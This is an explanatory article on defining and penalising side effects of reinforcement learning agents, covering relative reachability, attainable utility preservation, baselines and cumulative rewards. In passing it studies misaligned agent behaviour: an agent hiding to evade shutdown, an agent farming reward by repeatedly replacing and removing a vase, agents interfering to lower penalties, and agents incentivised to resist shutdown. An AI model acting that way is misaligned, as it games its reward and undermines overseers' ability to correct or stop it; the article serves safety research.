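# How to define side effects for AI agents that accumulate reward over time

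## What is a side effect, and how does an impact penalty discourage it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a program or a robot) learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The designer writes the rule that gives out the reward, and training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour earns the most. A side effect is a change the agent causes in its environment that its task did not require. To discourage side effects, researchers subtract from the reward an impact penalty that grows with the agent's effect on its environment. They developed most of these penalties on tasks that end in a goal state, such as reaching a door. Many agents instead keep collecting reward over time with no goal state to end the task, which makes it harder to say which changes the task required.

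*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the field's standard example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because a detour takes longer and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who led much of the later work, described a side effect on the podcast AXRP as an impact "that's unnecessary for achieving its objective". Breaking the vase is a side effect by this definition, since the robot could have gone around it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) used the example of making an omelette to show that irreversible damage is not always a side effect, because the task requires breaking eggs.

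The problem here is the reward, not the learning. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) count an effect as a side effect only if it would still occur with an oracle supplying the best possible behaviour for the reward as written. More training does not prevent such effects, and only helps the robot find the short path through the vase sooner.

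### Why a list of prohibitions runs out

Subtracting reward for breaking the vase would not discourage the robot from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could find and penalise every such disruption. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh) calls the full list clearly intractable. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) remarks that it may be easy to reward an agent for making a widget but hard to penalise everything that might go wrong along the way.

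In practice, designers watch the agent misbehave, add a term to the reward, and repeat. This is tedious and doesn't prevent side effects that nobody foresaw. The added rules can also cause problems. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reported that the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh often got stuck in San Francisco behind a stalled self-driving car. Its programmers had told it not to touch moving objects, so it would stop for something like a plastic bag in the wind.

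Several of these researchers connect the difficulty with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) describes it as the problem of stating in logic what an action changes without also stating the many things it leaves alone. For example, a database might need a statement that painting a block does not move it, and with a hundred kinds of action and a hundred properties, it might need close to ten thousand such statements. According to a later edition of the entry, logicians have more or less solved their version, often by assuming by default that a property keeps its value unless the theory gives a reason for it to change.

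The logician uses that default to predict what stays the same, but a reward designer has to decide what *ought* to stay the same. An impact penalty applies the same default by penalizing the agent for changing things. There is reason to expect this to be a decent default. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so its state already reflects what they want. If every vase in a busy room is whole, somebody has probably been taking care not to break them.

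Listing dangerous actions works when they are few and a program can recognise them. *RLVP* (2026) describes a training method that penalises specific, machine-checkable mistakes, such as executing a destructive command or issuing a call before its precondition holds. Even then, the wording of the penalty matters. A penalty on unproductive steps teaches the agent to take no steps at all, since that is the easiest way to avoid unproductive ones. An impact penalty meant for damage that nobody has listed can also teach inaction.

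### States, policies and values

The mathematics of these penalties uses the Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent in a changing world. It has a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent acts, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

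A toy version of the vase room is enough for the calculation. The robot can be at the near door, at the far door or in a corner between them. Walking straight between the doors takes one step and breaks the vase if it is intact. The robot can also go through the corner, which takes two steps, without touching anything. Each state consists of the robot's position and whether the vase is intact, so there are six states. The robot starts at the near door with the vase intact and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the far door, where the episode ends.

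A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over time, with each reward multiplied by γ once more for each later step. The value of a state is the expected return from there under a given policy, and the optimal value is the value under the best policy. If γ = 0.9 and a reward *n* steps away counts for 0.9ⁿ, the straight path is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.81. The best policy therefore takes the straight path and breaks the vase, for a gain of 0.09.

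### The penalty and its three parts

Most proposals for an impact penalty share one form, which Lindner and colleagues set out as follows:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, b)

Here *s* is the state the agent has reached, and *b* is the baseline state it is compared with. The deviation measure *d* expresses the difference between them as a number. The weight λ (β in some papers), which is zero or larger, sets how much reward each unit of deviation subtracts. The baseline may be the state in which the episode began, the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, or the state it would now be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. In the toy room nothing moves unless the robot moves it, so a robot that had done nothing would still be at the near door beside an intact vase. The calculations below use that state as the baseline.

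*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this form, defining an action's utility as its outcome minus β times a harm rate measured against a reference action. However, it penalizes only harm, while the earlier proposals mostly tried to penalize any change, harmful or not.

A designer could instead impose a hard constraint, for example that the agent must never make the starting state unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues reject this for general use because it rules out making the omelette, however large the reward. Under a penalty, the agent avoids walking through the vase because the small gain in reward is less than the penalty, but it still breaks the eggs because that gain is larger than the penalty. The formula compares the gain with the penalty and does not directly test whether an effect was *necessary*, so it matches the working definition only when λ is in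 the right range.

### Reversibility, and the hundredth vase

The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. To express it, Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state *x* from a state *s*:

R(s; x) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

*N* is the number of steps the policy takes to get from *s* to *x*, and E is the average over chance. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at *x*, shrinks as the route gets longer, and is 0 if no route exists. Setting γ to 1 gives the undiscounted version, which measures only whether the agent can ever get there. The reversibility penalty is 1 − R(s; b). In the toy room, a robot that took the detour could return to its starting state in two steps, so its penalty is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A robot that broke the vase can never return, so its penalty is 1.

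The flaw in this penalty is that it cannot exceed one, so it reaches its maximum after the first irreversible act, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. If the task requires an irreversible step, the penalty can no longer distinguish minor side effects from severe ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, observe that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would receive the same penalty. The penalty therefore gives an agent that has to break eggs no further reason to avoid setting the fire.

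*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments, includes a puzzle in which a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it sticks for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways, where it can still move. Either way, the agent can't restore the exact starting position, because it ends up on the other side of the box. The reversibility penalty is therefore at its maximum for both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one.

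### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues replaced the single question of whether the agent can get back with a count over all states. Relative reachability is the average loss in reachability, compared with the baseline:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The sum runs over every state *x*, and |S| is the number of states. In the box puzzle, pushing the box into the corner makes every arrangement with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it sideways makes far fewer arrangements unreachable, so the two routes now carry different penalties.

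For the toy room, the reachabilities with γ = 0.9 are these, treating the robot as free to carry on after it arrives:

| State to reach | From the baseline | After the straight path | After the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door, vase intact | 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Corner, vase intact | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Far door, vase intact | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Near door, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Corner, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
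| Far door, vase broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |

After taking the straight path, the robot can no longer reach any of the three states with an intact vase. The total loss is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and dividing it by six gives a penalty of 0.45. After the detour, two states are slightly further away, so the losses are only 0.19 and 0.09, and the penalty is 0.05. States that are now nearer do not offset the losses, because the "max" in the formula sets every gain to zero.

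The measure rises with the amount of damage, but not in proportion to it. Suppose the room held a hundred vases, and ignore discounting. Each vase is whole or broken, so breaking one puts half of all possible arrangements out of reach. Breaking a second raises the loss to three quarters, and breaking a third raises it to seven eighths. By the tenth vase the penalty is within a thousandth of its maximum, so the agent can break the rest with almost no further penalty. This happens because the measure gives every state equal weight. A measure that scored each vase separately would grow evenly, by a hundredth per vase, and the second deviation measure can do that.

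### Attainable utility

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) consider a designer who may have written the wrong reward and will want to correct it later. If the agent has already smashed expensive factory equipment, it can no longer do well at the corrected task. Nobody knows in advance what the correction will be, but the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. An agent that stays able to achieve many arbitrary goals will therefore probably stay able to achieve the right one too.

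Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent never pursues these. It only keeps track of how well it *could* do on each. In the notation used so far, the measure is the average change in their optimal values:

d(s; b) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σᵣ | Vᵣ(b) − Vᵣ(s) |

Vᵣ(s) is the optimal value of state *s* under the auxiliary reward *r*, and |𝓡| is the number of auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues compute the penalty from actions instead of states. For each auxiliary reward, they take the value of the action the agent is considering, assuming the agent acts optimally for that reward afterwards, and subtract the value of doing nothing for one step. They then add up the absolute differences. Relative reachability is nearly a special case, with one auxiliary reward per state that equals 1 on arrival there, but it treats gains differently.

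Suppose the toy room has three auxiliary rewards, each of which gives 1 the first time the agent reaches a certain place. The first is for reaching the near door with the vase intact. The other two are for reaching the corner and the far door, whether or not the vase is broken. At the baseline, their optimal values are 1, 0.9 and 0.9. After the straight path, the values are 0, 0.9 and 1, so the penalty is (1 + 0 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.37. After the detour, the values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the penalty is about 0.10.

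The 0.1 in both sums is a gain, because the robot is now nearer to the third reward than before. A truncated difference, like the "max" in relative reachability, ignores gains and would reduce the two penalties to 0.33 and 0.06. An absolute difference penalizes gains and losses alike. Turner and colleagues justify penalizing gains with the case of an agent that predicts its own shutdown. If the agent does nothing, it will be switched off and all its auxiliary values will fall to zero. Hiding in the factory keeps those values high, which counts as a gain compared with shutdown. A truncated penalty therefore ignores the evasion, while an absolute penalty gives it a large penalty. The drawback is that an absolute penalty also discourages improvements people would welcome, as Krakovna and colleagues concede. They treat the choice between truncated and absolute differences as separate from the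 choice between reachability and utility, since either measure can use either kind of difference.

### Setting the weight

In the toy room, we can calculate which values of λ work. Suppose the relative reachability penalty applies at every step, always measured against a baseline in which the robot stayed at the near door. The straight path then has a total value of 0.9 − 0.41λ, and the detour about 0.81 − 0.08λ. Below λ ≈ 0.27, the robot still goes through the vase. Between λ ≈ 0.27 and λ ≈ 10, it takes the detour, as intended. Above λ ≈ 10, the penalty for the detour exceeds its reward, so the robot stays where it is.

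A designer cannot count on such a comfortable margin. Lindner and colleagues report an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who wrote an early analysis of low-impact AI, that the useful range of λ can be very small and hard to find safely. The obvious procedure is to start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. If the steps are coarse, a single step may take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. The penalty also depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so multiplying them all by ten multiplies the penalty by ten. Turner and colleagues therefore divide the penalty by the total auxiliary value of doing nothing. In their test worlds, this makes λ = 1 a natural reference point. Ending the episode wipes out all auxiliary value, so reaching a goal worth 1 earns 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1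 never finishes.

Published tests can make tuning a penalty's weight look easier than it would be in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences. This is a reasonable way to compare penalties, but a designer who already had such a measure would have little need of an impact penalty.

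### Can a measure be neutral about values?

Much of the appeal of an impact penalty is that it might work without a theory of what people want. Human values are complicated, and "do not change much" sounds simpler. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave Krakovna two examples that suggest a penalty may still need such a theory. A butterfly's wingbeat, which may alter all the weather on Earth a year later, should probably not count as a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into a large city should. Both change the world enormously, and the difference seems to be that people care about one of the changes.

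In the best-known example, from Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019), a robot's fastest route runs through a shallow pool with a bucket of water at the edge. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. Whether the robot can kick the bucket into the pool reversibly depends on what people value about the water. If they care only about having a bucketful, they can refill it from the pool. If someone balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring the water takes a lot of work. If the water is from a dead husband's last bath, nothing can bring it back. Armstrong adds that always going around the pool doesn't solve the problem, because almost any action does irreparable harm according to *some* possible utility function, and a robot that avoided all such actions would never move.

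Turner disagreed in the discussion under Armstrong's post. He argued that attainable utility preservation is meant to stop the agent from taking away people's power to get what they want from it, not to work out what a minimal effect on people would be. For that purpose, the molecules in the bucket hardly matter. A far-sighted agent would walk round the bucket anyway, since kicking it disturbs most attainable utilities. Another commenter, Michael Cohen, gave a more specific defence. For most utility functions, losing the water is about as bad as paying to replace it, so an expensive mixture would automatically carry a higher penalty than a cheap one, without any information about human preferences.

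Cohen's argument deals fairly well with the industrial bucket but not with the bath water, which anyone could cheaply replace with a chemically identical bucketful, and which matters only because of what it means to one person. Krakovna made the same point when she replied to Turner that a measure with no access to preferences cannot distinguish a bucket with sentimental value from one without. On AXRP she said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and "value agnostic".

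She does not think this defeats the approach, because preferences can enter a penalty in more than one place. The weight λ sets how much the bucket matters relative to the task. If there is a fire on the far side of the pool, the designer sets λ low and the robot goes straight through. The designer can encode how much the bucket matters in itself in the weights on individual states or auxiliary rewards, which the formulas above set equal only for convenience. Preferences also enter through the choice of what a state records. If the designer leaves the vase out of the description of the toy room, so that a state is only the robot's position, the relative reachability penalty for the straight path drops from 0.45 to 0.03. Amodei and colleagues had already noticed that a spinning fan is either a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the representation.

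Adjusting λ alone cannot correct for a deviation measure that treats harmful and harmless effects alike. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system may well choose a reaction that releases a small amount of poison over one that releases a larger amount of oxygen. Lowering λ would not remove the poison, and raising it would eventually shut the plant down. Fixing the choice requires a deviation measure that distinguishes toxic from harmless waste, which somebody has to specify.

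The two sides nearly agreed on how much information about human preferences an impact measure can require. In the forum discussion, Krakovna argued that it may use human preferences as long as it needs less information about them than learning human values in full would. Armstrong accepted this, reasoning that people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact. Some of this information may not have to be supplied by people directly. The algorithm of Shah and colleagues infers preferences from the state in which the robot finds the world. In one test, it inferred that a person wanted a toy train kept running and had the robot fetch a battery for it, whereas the reachability penalty counted the battery change as damage. In another, the vase stood well away from any route the person would have taken, so its survival was not evidence that anyone cared about it, and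 the robot walked through it.

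## Why are side effects harder to define when reward accumulates?

The robot in the vase room has a goal-state task, which gives reward once and ends when the robot reaches the far door. A robot sent to the kitchen has the same kind of task. At the end, anyone can see whether the robot is in the kitchen, and can ask whether each change it made on the way was necessary to get there.

A machine that earns one point for each widget it makes has a cumulative task. The task is never finished, because even after a thousand widgets the next one earns a point. Lindner and colleagues give another example, an AI system that runs a chemical plant and receives reward in proportion to the production rate. They distinguish tasks with a goal state from tasks that give reward at various steps during an episode. In 2021 they wrote that working out which changes are consequences of the task was still an open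 issue for tasks of the second kind.

### Side effects of a plan with a goal

Side effects are easiest to define in symbolic planning, a branch of AI, because the program has an explicit goal. It searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve that goal, and it describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. Each action changes which facts are true. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect of a plan as any change it makes that the goal did not explicitly prescribe.

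This definition is broader than "a change the task did not require". If the goal is to have an omelette, the broken eggs are a side effect because they aren't part of the goal. This isn't a problem, because the planner allows side effects and looks for a change-minimising plan, meaning that no other plan that reaches the goal leaves the world closer to how it started. Every omelette plan breaks eggs, so the broken eggs don't affect which plan is best, but a plan that also sets fire to the kitchen is worse than one that doesn't. The changes a task requires are then the changes the best plan still makes.

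Klassen and colleagues find such a plan by adding extra actions to the planning problem. Once the goal holds, the planner takes a special "end" action and then has to tick off every fact that isn't part of the goal, with a penalty of 1 for each fact that has changed. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty therefore has the fewest side effects.

Counting changed facts ignores whether anyone minds the changes, so Klassen and colleagues also define side effects by how they affect other agents. A plan has a goal side effect if it leaves another agent unable to reach a goal that the agent could have reached before. It has a policy side effect if the other agent can no longer reach the goal by following its planned policy, even if another way remains. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon, which have three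 possible goals between them, cannot cross oil, and the truck can clean up at most three squares. Ordinary planning made 17 changes that were not part of the truck's goal and blocked all three animal goals. Minimising the number of changes cut this to 13 changes but still blocked all three goals. Minimising blocked goals left only one blocked, but planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

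All these definitions require the plan to end. In the truck example, the animals set out only after the truck finishes its journey. Klassen and colleagues list this as a limitation, since real agents often act at the same time. The definitions have a more basic problem with a widget machine, which never reaches the point where the planner would take the "end" action and start counting side effects. According to *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, research on side effects has, with few exceptions, used Markov decision processes or similar models instead. Reward can continue indefinitely in those models.

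### When more damage earns more reward

Suppose the widget machine can make widgets faster by letting paint splash on the floor. Whether the splashed paint is necessary depends on how many widgets the machine has to make. If the objective is to make as many widgets as possible, any damage that yields even one more widget is necessary, so it doesn't count as a side effect. If the objective is just to make some widgets, one carefully made widget is enough, and almost everything else the machine does to the factory is unnecessary. The instruction "Make widgets, one point each" doesn't specify which objective the designer meant.

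The same difficulty arises with the paperclip maximiser, a famous imaginary AI that causes a catastrophe by trying to make as many paperclips as possible. On AXRP, Krakovna called its conversion of the Earth into paperclips a side effect, and a definition of side effects should surely cover it. But the conversion doesn't fit her own definition, an unnecessary impact, because an AI can't make as many paperclips as possible while leaving most of the Earth alone. Converting the Earth would be unnecessary only if the AI had a smaller goal, such as making a thousand boxes of paperclips.

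Damage that earns the agent nothing is still clearly a side effect. For example, if a widget-making machine knocks over a shelf and this doesn't help it make more widgets, it could have left the shelf standing and earned just as much reward. The hard cases are what Burden and colleagues call "reward trade-off" effects, in which an agent uses up limited resources it shares with people because doing so earns it more reward.

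Goal-state tasks have a mild version of this problem. Krakovna and colleagues describe the robot's objective in the vase example as getting from A to B "as quickly as possible". Taken literally, that objective requires breaking the vase, since the detour is slower. People call the broken vase a side effect because they assume that the task is to reach B and that the robot can take a little longer to do it. An agent that accumulates reward lacks the natural cut-off that a goal state provides for how much it has to achieve.

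### Side effects relative to a required return

One repair is for the designer to supply the cut-off. Let V(π) be the expected return of a policy π, let I(π) be its impact on some chosen measure, and let *R* be the return the designer requires. The impact the task requires is then the smallest impact of any policy that earns at least *R*:

I\*(R) = min I(π), over policies with V(π) ≥ R

If a policy π earns at least *R*, its side effects are I(π) − I\*(R), its impact minus the least impact any such policy can have. This extends the idea of a change-minimising plan to cumulative tasks by replacing "reaches the goal" with "earns at least *R*".

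Here is an illustration with made-up numbers, for a machine that has five policies to choose from:

| Policy | Return | Impact | Excess impact if R = 75 | Excess impact if R = 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 0 | 0 | earns too little | earns too little |
| Run the line slowly | 60 | 2 | earns too little | earns too little |
| Run it fast and splash paint | 80 | 5 | 0 | earns too little |
| Skip repairs and wear out the belt | 90 | 15 | 10 | earns too little |
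| Strip other machines for parts | 100 | 40 | 35 | 0 |

If the designer requires 75, wearing out the belt or stripping the other machines is a side effect by this definition, but splashing paint is not. If the designer requires 95, the agent can comply only by stripping the other machines, so by the same definition doing so has no side effects.

Choosing a penalty weight λ is much the same decision. If the machine maximises its return minus λ times its impact, any λ between 1 and about 6.7 makes it run the line fast and splash paint, just as *R* = 75 does. Lindner and colleagues describe λ as the multiplier of an implied constraint, meaning that an agent with a given penalty weight behaves as it would under some fixed limit.

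The two methods can still disagree. Suppose the fast line earned only 65. It would still be the least damaging of the five policies that earn at least 62, but no value of λ would select it, so lowering λ in smaller steps would not help. With λ above about 2.3, the machine would choose the slow line, and below that it would wear out the belt or do something worse.

Krakovna and colleagues used something close to a required return to set the weight in their 2020 experiments. They tried eight weights between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or 90% of it if the agent used a neural network to estimate the penalty. This worked because their tasks had an obvious maximum. In the largest puzzle, the agent earned 1 for each of three coins, so the full reward was 3. In the widget factory, the full reward is 100, and the agent can earn it only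 by stripping the other machines. Earning 90% would still mean wearing out the belt, so a rule that is sensible for coins would permit most of the available damage in the factory.

So the designer still has to choose *R*, and there are reasons to choose a low value. Turner and colleagues also give the example of a widget factory, where the true task includes not spilling paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring workers. They can accept an agent that wastes time pacing the factory floor, but not one that destroys things that matter to the true task. SafeLife, a benchmark based on a grid of living and dead cells, has a built-in requirement of this kind. In the task Burden and colleagues used, the exit opens only after the agent fills more than half of the marked squares, although the agent earns reward for filling the others too.

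Burden and colleagues warn that even when the reward is capped at *R*, an agent may take more than its task needs. If the reward in the table were capped at 75, the last three policies would all earn the same, and the agent would have no reason to prefer splashing paint to stripping machines. The agent also has to minimise its impact, so the designer needs an impact measure, which brings all the difficulties of deciding what people value.

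Even with a good measure, the definition gives the amount of side effects but does not identify them. Suppose another policy also returned 80 with an impact of 5, but flooded the yard instead of splashing paint. Neither policy would have any excess impact, even though the task didn't require the flood or the splashed paint. The designer also has to decide when the machine should earn its return. If the machine had to reach a total, it could work at full speed for a month and then stop, whereas a required rate would keep it working.

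*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the idea of necessity and suggests that a negative side effect is one that reduces the value attainable under the true reward function, which the agent doesn't know. This definition doesn't need a goal state or a required return, so it applies to making widgets as easily as to crossing a room. If the factory's owners want its other machines intact, stripping them can be a negative side effect no matter how many widgets that yields. But nobody has written down the true reward function, and writing down constraints on the agent's behaviour instead might not be easier, since Turner and colleagues consider those hard to specify too.

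### Rewards for events and rewards for states

Cumulative tasks also differ in whether they reward events or states. The agent receives an event-based reward when something happens, such as a finished widget leaving the line, and a state-based reward at every step while some condition holds, such as a greenhouse staying at 20 degrees. The difference hardly matters for a robot whose episode ends when it reaches the kitchen, since it receives the reward once either way. If the episode continues and the discount factor is 0.99, one point received now is worth 1, while one point at every step from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

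An agent with an event-based reward keeps the reward even if the result doesn't last, so it may be able to earn more by undoing its work and repeating it. Krakovna said on AXRP that in the first version of a test that rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, the agent kept putting the vase back and taking it off again. She changed the test so that a vase put back on the belt moved out of reach, which she called "a bit of a hack". SafeLife avoids the problem by subtracting a point whenever the agent destroys a cell it was rewarded for creating, so emptying and refilling a square earns nothing.

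A state-based reward gives the agent a reason to preserve the result, because it would lose all later reward if it broke the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using this kind of reward when the result of a task is supposed to last. Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it pursue the rewarded states regardless of what else it damages. They also warn that an agent that earns reward for as long as it runs has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down. The widget machine has that reason too, since it couldn't make any more widgets after a shutdown.

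### Charging once or at every step

Penalties can also fall once or at every step, and in a cumulative task this can decide whether they work at all. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the widget machine can do some permanent damage to the factory that earns it an extra 0.1 per step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra reward is worth

0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

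If the machine receives a penalty of 5 once, when it does the damage, it still gains 5 overall, and the reward from the damage exceeds the penalty after 69 steps. If it receives a penalty of 5 at every step while the damage lasts, the penalties add up to 500, and the damage leaves it with a net loss of 490.

A penalty of 500 is much heavier than one of 5, and a single charge of 11 would also have deterred the machine. But a single charge has to grow with how far ahead the agent values reward. At a discount factor of 0.999 the extra reward is worth 100, and at 0.9999 it is worth 1,000. Without discounting, its value has no limit, so a long enough stream of reward can outweigh any fixed single charge. A charge at every step only has to be larger than 0.1, whatever the discount factor, because it continues for as long as the extra reward does.

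This matters because some of the penalties that researchers use have a maximum. Relative reachability never exceeds 1, so a single penalty based on it never exceeds its weight, λ. With λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent penalized once would gain from any damage that earned it more than 0.01 reward per step. The designer could raise λ, but that would also raise the penalty for changes the task requires.

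Penalizing the agent at every step causes the opposite problem when the reward comes only once. Suppose an agent earns 1 for making an omelette and then keeps running, with a penalty of 0.05 per step for the broken eggs. The penalties eventually add up to 5, so the agent never makes the omelette. In a goal-state task, the episode would end once the omelette was made, and so would the penalties.

How often an agent is penalised for a change depends on what the penalty compares the world with. Krakovna and colleagues explain that comparing it with a world in which the agent never acted penalises a lasting change at every step, while comparing it with a world in which the agent skipped only its last action penalises each change once.

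## What should the agent's effects be compared with?

Published impact penalties use three baselines: the starting-state baseline, the initial inaction baseline (what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start) and the stepwise inaction baseline (what would have happened if it had skipped only its last action).

Let F(s) be the state that follows *s* if the agent does nothing for one step, and let Fᵗ(s) be the state that follows if it does nothing for *t* steps. If sₜ is the actual state after *t* steps, the baselines at that moment are:

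- Starting state: b = s₀
- Initial inaction: b = Fᵗ(s₀)
- Stepwise inaction: b = F(sₜ₋₁)

To show how they differ, we can place the widget machine next to a man who has a plate of ten biscuits and eats one at every step. The machine splashes a patch of paint on the floor while making its first widget and another while making its third, but none while making its second. The deviation measure in this example adds the difference in the number of biscuits to the difference in the number of patches.

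| Step | Actual state | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 biscuits, 1 patch | 10 and 0, deviation 2 | 9 and 0, deviation 1 | 9 and 0, deviation 1 |
| 2 | 8 biscuits, 1 patch | 10 and 0, deviation 3 | 8 and 0, deviation 1 | 8 and 1, deviation 0 |
| 3 | 7 biscuits, 2 patches | 10 and 0, deviation 5 | 7 and 0, deviation 2 | 7 and 1, deviation 1 |
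| Total | | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The stepwise baseline penalizes the machine once for each patch of paint. The initial inaction baseline penalizes it for a patch at every step while the patch is there, so the total penalty is 3 for the first patch and 1 for the second. The starting-state baseline also penalizes the paint at every step, and adds 6 for biscuits the machine never touched.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to avoid penalizing the agent repeatedly for one action and to ensure that the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. They also pointed out that each baseline assumes something different about how the world comes to match what people want. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged things as they want them. The initial inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will lead to what people want if the agent doesn't interfere.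 The stepwise baseline assumes that people keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

### A world in which the AI never ran

The idea of comparing the world with an agent to the world without it comes from Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). Their baseline was the world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through something like an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If X is the event that the signal gets through, the AI has a low impact when the world given X is not too different from the world given not-X.

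One of their measures of the difference uses millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest change that X makes to the probability of any combination of these quantities' values. *Reduced impact AI* describes a similar set-up with an electron travelling down a wire, and measures impact by how much evidence of the AI's existence a later state of the world would contain.

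Later researchers mostly replaced "never turned on" with a "no-op", an action that does nothing, which is easy to include in a simulation. Lindner and colleagues note that the two differ slightly because an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. To remove that influence, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside could tell whether it was running, and only its decisions could make a difference. They also recognized that if the signal failed, people would probably try to turn the AI on again, so the world without the AI might soon contain one.

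### Interference and the sushi belt

In the biscuit example, the machine could cut its starting-state penalty by 6 if it used its first step to move the plate out of the man's reach. This is interference, which means acting to stop changes the agent did not cause, only to lower its penalty. Under the initial inaction baseline, moving the plate would instead add 1, then 2, then 3 to the penalty, because the man eats his biscuits in the comparison world. Under the stepwise baseline, it would add 1 at that step and nothing afterwards.

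Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to test for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a diner eats the sushi if the dish reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether it avoids the dish or steps into the dish's square and knocks the dish off the belt.

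Once the diner has eaten, the agent can't reach any state that contains the sushi. Relative reachability with a starting-state baseline counts those states as losses, so the agent can avoid that penalty by taking the food away. With either inaction baseline, the diner also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty and the agent gains nothing by preventing it.

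Krakovna and colleagues combined each of the three baselines with eight versions of the deviation measure. The versions were variants of the reversibility penalty, relative reachability and attainable utility, with or without discounting and with truncated or absolute differences, excluding combinations that did not apply or did not converge. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration, and each result is an average over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 means the unsafe behaviour. The table gives the results for the sushi belt and for the puzzle in which the agent can irreversibly push a box into a corner.

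| Test and deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, reversibility penalty | much as with no penalty | near 1 | near 1 |
| Sushi, relative reachability and attainable utility | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Box, reversibility penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Box, relative reachability and attainable utility | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi belt and 0 on the box, so two of the penalties made the agent behave worse on the sushi belt than it would have without one. The choice between relative reachability and attainable utility made no difference on the sushi belt, so interference comes from the baseline. Changing the baseline made no difference on the box, which means the failure to distinguish a cornered box from a movable one comes from the deviation measure.

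The reversibility penalty avoided interference with a starting-state baseline, but this is weak evidence in its favor. Once the belt has moved, the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum and doesn't affect which route the agent takes. Krakovna said on AXRP (2021) that this was an artifact of the grid world. In a similar test by Turner and colleagues, a pallet moves towards a person and the agent can block it. Of the six penalized agents they compared, only the one with a starting-state baseline blocked the pallet.

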